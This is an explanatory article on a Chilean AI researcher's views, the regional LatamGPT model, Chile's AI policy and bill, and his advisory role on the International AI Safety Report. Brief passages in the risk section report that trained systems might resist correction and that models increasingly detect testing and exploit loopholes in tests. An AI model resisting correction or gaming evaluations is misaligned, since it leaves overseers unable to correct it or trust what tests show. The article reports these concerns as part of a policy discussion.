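General models seem to know the well-known facts about Latin America and miss the obscure ones. In *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (2026), the general model Mistral-large, when asked in Spanish, correctly answered 85.4% of questions about Spanish-speaking Latin America and 87.6% of questions about Spain. Every model in the study did better on Spain, but Mistral-large's gap was small. PatagonIA, another model made for the region, did no better than medium-sized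 general models. On CHOCLO, however, all four of Araujo's models got most of the questions wrong.

Another objection is that CENIA cannot spend anything like what the leading labs do. Soto's reply, quoted in *Latam-GPT: Meet the Open Source AI of Latin America*, is that "we're not looking to compete with OpenAI, DeepSeek, or Google". Rodrigo Durán, CENIA's manager, also told Bove (2026) in *Inteligencia artificial* that the project does not aim to compete. Soto describes the model as an engine on which governments, universities and start-ups can build their own products.

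This reply leaves out the cheap open models from China and elsewhere, which are also engines. A town council that wants a chatbot can download Qwen or Gemma, which reason better than LatamGPT and need much less hardware. LatamGPT's parameters alone take up about 140 gigabytes of memory, which usually requires several expensive GPUs.

A better defence is that the project's value lies outside the model. Araujo, who admires the project, argues that the weights will be out of date within months while the regional text and the tests will last. Developers could add the text to any model, or let a model look up facts in it when answering questions. The team's experience also matters, because few teams in the region had trained a model of this size before. OECD's *Latam‑GPT* (2026) describes the project as a broader effort to build skills, datasets and infrastructure. Both points support Soto's case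 for cooperation, but they would also support spending the next $3 million on data instead of another model.

Further training could help most with indigenous languages. HiTZ, the Basque research centre behind *Latxa Llama 3.1 70B Instruct v2*, trained the same family of Llama models on Basque text and reported large gains on Basque tests. General models are trained on far less Basque than Spanish, so there was more room to improve. Mapudungun or Quechua might benefit in the same way, but they have little written text to train on. The LatamGPT team hoped to include indigenous languages, but version 1.0 officially supports only Spanish, Portuguese and English. CENIA has a separate translator for Mapudungun and Rapa Nui, which for now probably helps their speakers more than LatamGPT does.

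### Who uses it

There is little evidence that people are using LatamGPT. Its page on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, showed 891 downloads in late July 2026, and one user had reported that the model got stuck repeating a word. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one company can serve many people from a single copy. In Chile, CENIA and its government partners had identified 15 projects that would use the model directly or indirectly for public problems such as municipal paperwork, but that was in 2025, before its release.

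In October 2026, Microsoft and CENIA signed a two-year memorandum to support LatamGPT, according to TeleSemana's *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure* (2026). Microsoft will provide $250,000 in credits until February 2027 for Azure, its cloud service, which LatamGPT already uses. The two also plan case studies in education, health and public services. LatamGPT therefore relies on Meta for its starting point, Amazon for most of its training and Microsoft for its daily operation, although its supporters present it as a step towards technological sovereignty. Tech Policy Press' *LatamGPT Navigates the Gap Between Regional Aspiration and Market Realities* similarly criticises how few companies control the market.

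The model is also less open than the 2025 essay recommends. The essay calls for countries to share data, training code and technical knowledge as well as a model's parameters. CENIA has released the parameters and CHOCLO, but Meta's licence still governs how people may use the model.

### Shared machines and shared rules

Asking permission for data is slow and limits how much a project can collect. Projects need permission because training a model involves copying text, and copyright law generally reserves copying to the owner. Some legal systems, including the European Union's, have an exception for text and data mining, which lets researchers copy works to analyse them by computer. Most of Latin America has no such exception. At the launch of the 2026 index, its presenters said this gap makes local training more expensive and exposes developers to lawsuits, TeleSemana reported. They gave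 LatamGPT as an example, saying its data agreements had limited its scale, and proposed rules that meet the needs of research.

A copyright exception would give authors and publishers less control over their work, and foreign companies could use the exception as easily as CENIA could. Patricia Díaz, the Uruguayan lawyer who advises LatamGPT on copyright, has pointed to international efforts to combine access with fair payment. The project's careful approach also covers only the text it added, because Meta chose the 15 trillion tokens the model was trained on earlier.

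Soto has said much more about shared machines and data than about shared rules. When RedCLARA asked him how international cooperation could speed up policies, he talked about open tools. The 2025 essay asks countries to harmonise regulation, with common standards and "sandboxes" where companies can test products under supervision, arguing that this would give the region more bargaining power and make it harder for companies to seek out the country with the weakest rules. But in "Time to act", the opening statement of the same volume, Soto and Durán complain that the region often puts regulatory debates first and may hold back useful technology as a result. These texts suggest that he favours common rules mainly where they make it easier to build things.

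Governments have made more progress on principles than on computing hardware. Ministers and senior officials adopted the Santiago Declaration on ethical AI in October 2023 and the Montevideo Declaration a year later, but neither is binding. CENIA contributes to regional policy mainly through the index. The European Union provided funding for the 2025 edition through its Digital Alliance with Latin America and the Caribbean, and ECLAC treats the index as a way to track progress on eLAC2026, the region's shared digital agenda.

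The partners stress different things. At the 2026 launch, the EU's ambassador to Chile, Claudia Gintersdorfer, stressed human rights and Europe's experience with regulation, while the index's presenters stressed that no country in the region can become self-sufficient in technology. El Economista's *América Latina quiere desarrollar IA propia* (2026) summed up the regional aim as shared infrastructure and common rules for using data. A group of countries could start on the infrastructure with a budget and a site, but each country's legislature would have to pass a text-and-data-mining exception.

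## What does he say about AI's risks and how to regulate it?

Soto describes AI as a tool, and he thinks its dangers depend mostly on how people use it and who gets the benefits. In recent years he has worried most about jobs. He wants scientists to work on alignment and governments to regulate AI's harms, but he has said little about how to do either. His position on the AI bill now before Chile's Senate is unclear.

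### From empowerment to "cognitive tractors"

In 2022, the newspaper La Tercera asked several experts whether AI would become more intelligent than people. According to a summary by CENIA, Soto replied that people's expectations came largely from films and that such technology did not exist. He described automation as "more than a replacement, an empowerment". His example was Zippedi's robot, which travels about 1.2 kilometres through a shop each night and checks some 20,000 products, more than any person could.

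That example suits his argument because few shops would have paid staff to check 20,000 products a night, so the robot mostly does work that nobody did before. But a machine could take over most of a translator's or call-centre worker's job. Soto also said that AI should reach everyone instead of a few, and warned that people could use it maliciously, which he wanted to counter by training the population.

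ChatGPT then brought him an "avalanche" of interview requests. In *The revolution of artificial intelligence* (2023), a column for CENIA's website, Soto complained that 99.9% of these interviews were about whether machines would replace us, whether they would have feelings, or whether "that letter" would be AI's tombstone. He probably meant the March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

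He called the "us versus machines" scenario far from reality, arguing that ChatGPT, like other machines, is a tool at people's disposal. But he ended the column by calling the ethical debate "more crucial than ever", because these systems cannot tell right from wrong or danger from safety. He said the great challenge for AI scientists was to understand the systems in depth and align them with human values, and that the challenge for the authorities was to understand what the technology can do and regulate its negative effects.

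These two positions are compatible if misalignment just means that the tool is faulty. A chatbot can give someone dangerous medical advice without being hostile to anyone. Many safety researchers also worry that training could give a system goals its makers did not intend, and that a system able to plan and act for itself might then resist correction. Calling AI a tool doesn't settle this, because the dispute is about whether such a system would still behave like one. The problem was easier to set aside in early 2023, when ChatGPT did little more than answer questions.

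By 2025, Soto sounded more worried. He told RedCLARA that people's concerns about AI were legitimate and that "we must keep technology under control". One of his main concerns was disruption to the labour market. He compared AI systems to "cognitive tractors" that would do to mental work what tractors did to work with hoes and rakes. For him, the key question was whether all of society would benefit or only a select few.

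His public views have changed most clearly on automation. In 2022 he presented it mainly as help for workers. In 2025 he expected it to affect many of their tasks and feared that some people would lose out, though he still insisted on wide access.

The comparison with tractors may be gloomier than he intended. Tractors made food cheaper and farm work less exhausting, but they also helped eliminate most farm jobs. Farming employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and about 2% in 2000. Many of those who left farming, or their children, found work in factories and later in offices, doing work that machines could not. If AI takes over office work too, it is much less obvious where people would go next. The move out of farming also took several generations, and AI could spread far more quickly.

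In December 2025, Soto told TVN that using AI "de forma virtuosa" (in a virtuous way) is a challenge. He had earlier told RedCLARA that virtuous AI empowers society and always serves people. This is a reasonable aim, but almost anyone on either side of a debate about regulation could agree with it.

According to Silva's introduction to the June 2026 Diario Financiero interview, Soto expected household robots within five years and an effect on employment different from the one companies promise. He also did not rule out that machines could become self-aware.

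Soto had already brought up robots in the 2023 column, where he imagined telling a "GPT-Robot" to do the dishes. The forecast about jobs is hard to interpret because companies promise both higher productivity and new kinds of work, and Silva doesn't make clear which of these Soto doubts.

His openness to machine self-awareness is newer. In 2023, he was tired of hearing certain questions, including whether machines would have feelings. He now doesn't rule out self-awareness, but that doesn't mean he expects it. Nor does it show that he has started to fear a loss of control, since a machine could be self-aware and harmless, or could pursue a harmful goal very competently without any inner life.

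### His role in the International AI Safety Report

The governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, commissioned the International AI Safety Report to give policymakers a shared account of the science. Soto has been involved since the first edition, and *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) lists him among its many authors. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a shorter text on safeguards from November 2025, credits him as a senior adviser.

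The second full edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), came out in February 2026 and again lists Soto as a senior adviser. He is one of 24 senior advisers and one of two from Latin American universities, the other being Teresa Ludermir of the Federal University of Pernambuco in Brazil. The list gives Soto's affiliation as the Católica and does not mention CENIA.

Senior advisers review a consolidated draft after outside specialists have commented on early drafts. Representatives of companies and civil society and a panel of government nominees also review the consolidated draft. The writers consider all this feedback but have full discretion over the content, and Bengio, as chair, has ultimate responsibility for it.

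Soto's name on the list does not show that he agrees with every finding. The text carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any individual in the writing or advisory groups. Its senior advisers also include people with very different views, such as Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, who argues that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will take decades to unfold.

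Soto does not represent Chile either. Governments nominate members to a separate Expert Advisory Panel, and Chile nominated Raquel Pezoa of the Universidad Técnica Federico Santa María, according to the membership list the British government published in July 2025 under the title *International AI Safety Report*. The panel gives technical feedback and does not endorse any policy.

### How his views compare with the report's findings

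The 2026 edition covers research published before December 2025, so its judgements about what AI can do predate the models released in 2026. Its scope is also narrower than the first edition's, because Bengio and colleagues limited it to risks from the most capable general-purpose AI and left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm.

Soto comes closest to the report's views when he discusses jobs. Bengio and colleagues expect general-purpose AI to automate a wide range of cognitive tasks, especially in knowledge work, which is more or less what Soto means by cognitive tractors. They also cite early studies, which he doesn't mention, that found no effect on total employment but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. Some economists expect new jobs to make up for the losses, while others expect much lower employment and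 wages.

These effects could reach Latin America later. Bengio and colleagues estimate that probably under 10% of people use AI across much of the region, compared with more than half in some countries. This seems to conflict with the web traffic in Soto's own index, which suggests that Latin Americans use AI about as much as anyone. But web traffic measures visits rather than users, and a fairly small group of heavy users could produce a lot of visits.

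Soto has been right about misuse in general terms but has given few specifics. He warned of malicious use in 2022 and called for its regulation in 2023, but he mentions neither biological weapons nor cyberattacks in the column or the RedCLARA interview. Bengio and colleagues describe fraud, blackmail, fake intimate images and cyberattacks that are already happening, and a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. They also report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because the companies could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Soto's proposal to train the population might help people recognise scams, but it would do little against biological weapons.

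They differ most on loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues define as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Bengio's group judged that the systems of 2025 could not do this but were improving in relevant ways, such as working autonomously. Models had also become more likely to detect when someone was testing them and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so developers could miss a dangerous ability before release.

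Soto's dismissal of "us versus machines" is compatible with the finding about the systems of 2025, but he was writing in 2023 and did not discuss what later systems might do. When he told RedCLARA that we must keep technology under control, he explained that technology is a means to an end. This point about society's priorities applies equally to cars, and he did not address whether engineers could stop a system that was working against them.

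The report also raises a problem for Soto's case for openness. Bengio and colleagues agree with him that open models bring benefits, particularly to people with fewer resources. But a developer cannot recall a model once others have downloaded it, and users can remove its safeguards and run it where nobody monitors them. The *Second Key Update* put the best open models less than a year behind the best closed ones.

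LatamGPT itself adds very little to this risk, because anyone with bad intentions could already download a stronger model. The difficulty is with openness as a general principle. Soto told RedCLARA that open collaboration and knowledge sharing are virtuous in themselves, but he did not say whether any model is too dangerous to publish. He is well placed to answer that question, since he both advises on this report and promotes open models.

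### The 2024 National AI Policy

Soto had a more direct role in Chile's own policy. Gobierno de Chile's *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2024), the illustrated edition of the updated National AI Policy, lists him as one of 11 members of the expert committee that reviewed the draft and suggested changes in 2023. More than 300 people also joined discussions around the country that year, and 640 answered an online consultation in early 2024. The published text does not show which ideas came from Soto.

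President Gabriel Boric's government approved the update by decree in April 2024, and the official gazette, the Diario Oficial, published it the following January as *Aprueba actualización de la "Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial"* (2025). It runs until 2031, like the original 2021 policy. Most of the new material concerns governance and ethics, with added goals on children, the environment, disinformation and the state's use of AI.

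The drafters want AI to respect human dignity, allow people to control and supervise it properly, and withstand unexpected problems and attempts at tampering. To achieve this, they propose a comprehensive regulatory framework, minimum requirements such as transparency and accountability, and ethical conditions for AI that the state buys. The 2021 version used more cautious language about building "regulatory certainties".

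All three goals on work were new in 2024, and they match the concern Soto voiced a year later. The government planned to forecast which jobs AI would change, help people retrain for formal jobs at less risk of automation, and revise labour law to protect workers' rights. The drafters cited a World Economic Forum forecast that machines would do 42% of business tasks by 2027. That would be a rise of only eight percentage points, since employers in the Forum's survey estimated that machines already did 34% in 2023.

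None of the policy's objectives is to test advanced models for dangerous abilities. This is understandable because nobody in Chile trains such models, since developing a leading one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues. But Chileans use models from abroad, and the policy largely leaves others to judge whether those are safe.

The policy's evidence of success is also somewhat circular. It cites Chile's first place in ILIA, which awards points for having such a policy. It also lists the creation of CENIA among the country's achievements, and CENIA's director sat on the policy's expert committee.

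### The AI bill

Binding rules have to come from Congress, and Boric's government sent it an AI bill in 2024. La Tercera dates the bill to 2023, probably because Congress merged it with one that deputies introduced that year.

The drafters took the European Union's AI Act as their model. The more harm a system can do, the more duties fall on whoever develops or uses it. CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley* (2026) describes four levels of risk:

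- **Unacceptable:** the bill would ban these systems. They include social scoring (rating people on their behaviour), manipulation that causes harm, and live facial recognition or similar identification in public places, with narrow exceptions.
- **High:** strict limits and extra duties would apply to AI used in areas such as education, employment, health and public order.
- **Limited:** these systems would carry lighter obligations.
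- **No evident risk:** this covers everything else, probably including a robot that reads price labels.

The rules would apply to companies that supply, deploy, import or distribute AI, including foreign ones domiciled in Chile. A new authority would supervise them, audit high-risk systems and impose fines of up to 20,000 UTM, an inflation-adjusted Chilean accounting unit. That is about 1.4 billion pesos, or $1.6 million, at June 2026 values. Fines under the European law can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Chile's maximum fine could ruin a start-up but would have little effect on a company like Google.

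Risk levels based on use suit the idea of AI as a tool. The law could treat the same language model as harmless when it drafts menus and high-risk when it screens job applicants. These levels are less suited to loss of control, because that danger comes from what the model can do, regardless of its intended use.

The case for the bill is that people should have rights against an algorithm before it harms them. The main opposition comes from the government of José Antonio Kast, who succeeded Boric in March 2026. T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026) reports that his science minister, Ximena Lincolao, called the bill "incongruent" and objected that it copies a European approach based on preventing risks and banning things. She wanted to replace the entire bill with one that encourages investment and innovation, drawing on the United States and Singapore.

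Which side is right depends partly on who would bear the burden. A multinational that already complies with European law would find much of the Chilean bill familiar, but a small Chilean company that sells only at home would have to start from nothing, and both governments said they wanted to help such companies. A light law, however, could leave a job applicant with no way to find out why a machine rejected her. Experts quoted in *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno* (Corvalán, 2026) warned that the challenge would be to cut bureaucracy without leaving rights unprotected. In *Ley de IA en Chile*, Gandolfi (2026) similarly argued that the country needs rules that protect people while it builds its own capacity in AI.

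Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait for proof. This seems to support rules that are easy to revise more than it supports either of Chile's two texts.

By early November, the finance ministry, the president's advisers and the ministry that handles relations with Congress had all objected to Lincolao's replacement draft, according to Cooperativa's *"Pasada de máquina" de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (2026). One dispute was over a tax break that would let technology companies deduct the full cost of an investment at once. A company that spent $10 million on servers could deduct all of it from that year's taxable profit instead of spreading it over several years, so the state would collect less tax in the short term.

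The Senate's committee on future challenges, which had convened Soto's working group in 2019, waited for the government's text. When it did not arrive, the committee voted unanimously in November 2026 to approve the existing bill in general and send it to the full Senate. This vote means only that the senators agree there should be a law, and they still have to debate each article. They set a provisional deadline of 4 December for everyone, including the science ministry, to propose amendments.

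A separate bill, easily confused with this one, covers deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video). The Chamber of Deputies approved the deepfake bill in general in July 2026, with 128 votes in favour, according to Cooperativa's *Diputados aprobaron en general proyecto que regula la IA* (2026). It would create a right to "digital integrity" and put obligations on platforms and people who make content.

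Soto's position on the AI bill is hard to establish. He does not discuss it in the RedCLARA interview, and CNN Chile's account of the bill does not quote him. His other statements and policy work give mixed evidence. In 2023 he asked the authorities to regulate AI's harms, and he then advised on a policy that promised a comprehensive framework. But in the 2025 index, he and Rodrigo Durán complained that the region puts regulatory debates first, which is close to Lincolao's objection.

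Durán has spoken more plainly about risk, but Soto may not share his views. In September 2026, Durán said that AI carries no "risk in itself" and that the real danger is AI in the wrong hands, according to Ferraro (2026), in *Rodrigo Durán, gerente de Cenia*. Soto also calls AI a tool, but he wrote in 2023 that scientists still had to learn how to align it with human values. That would be necessary even if every user meant well.
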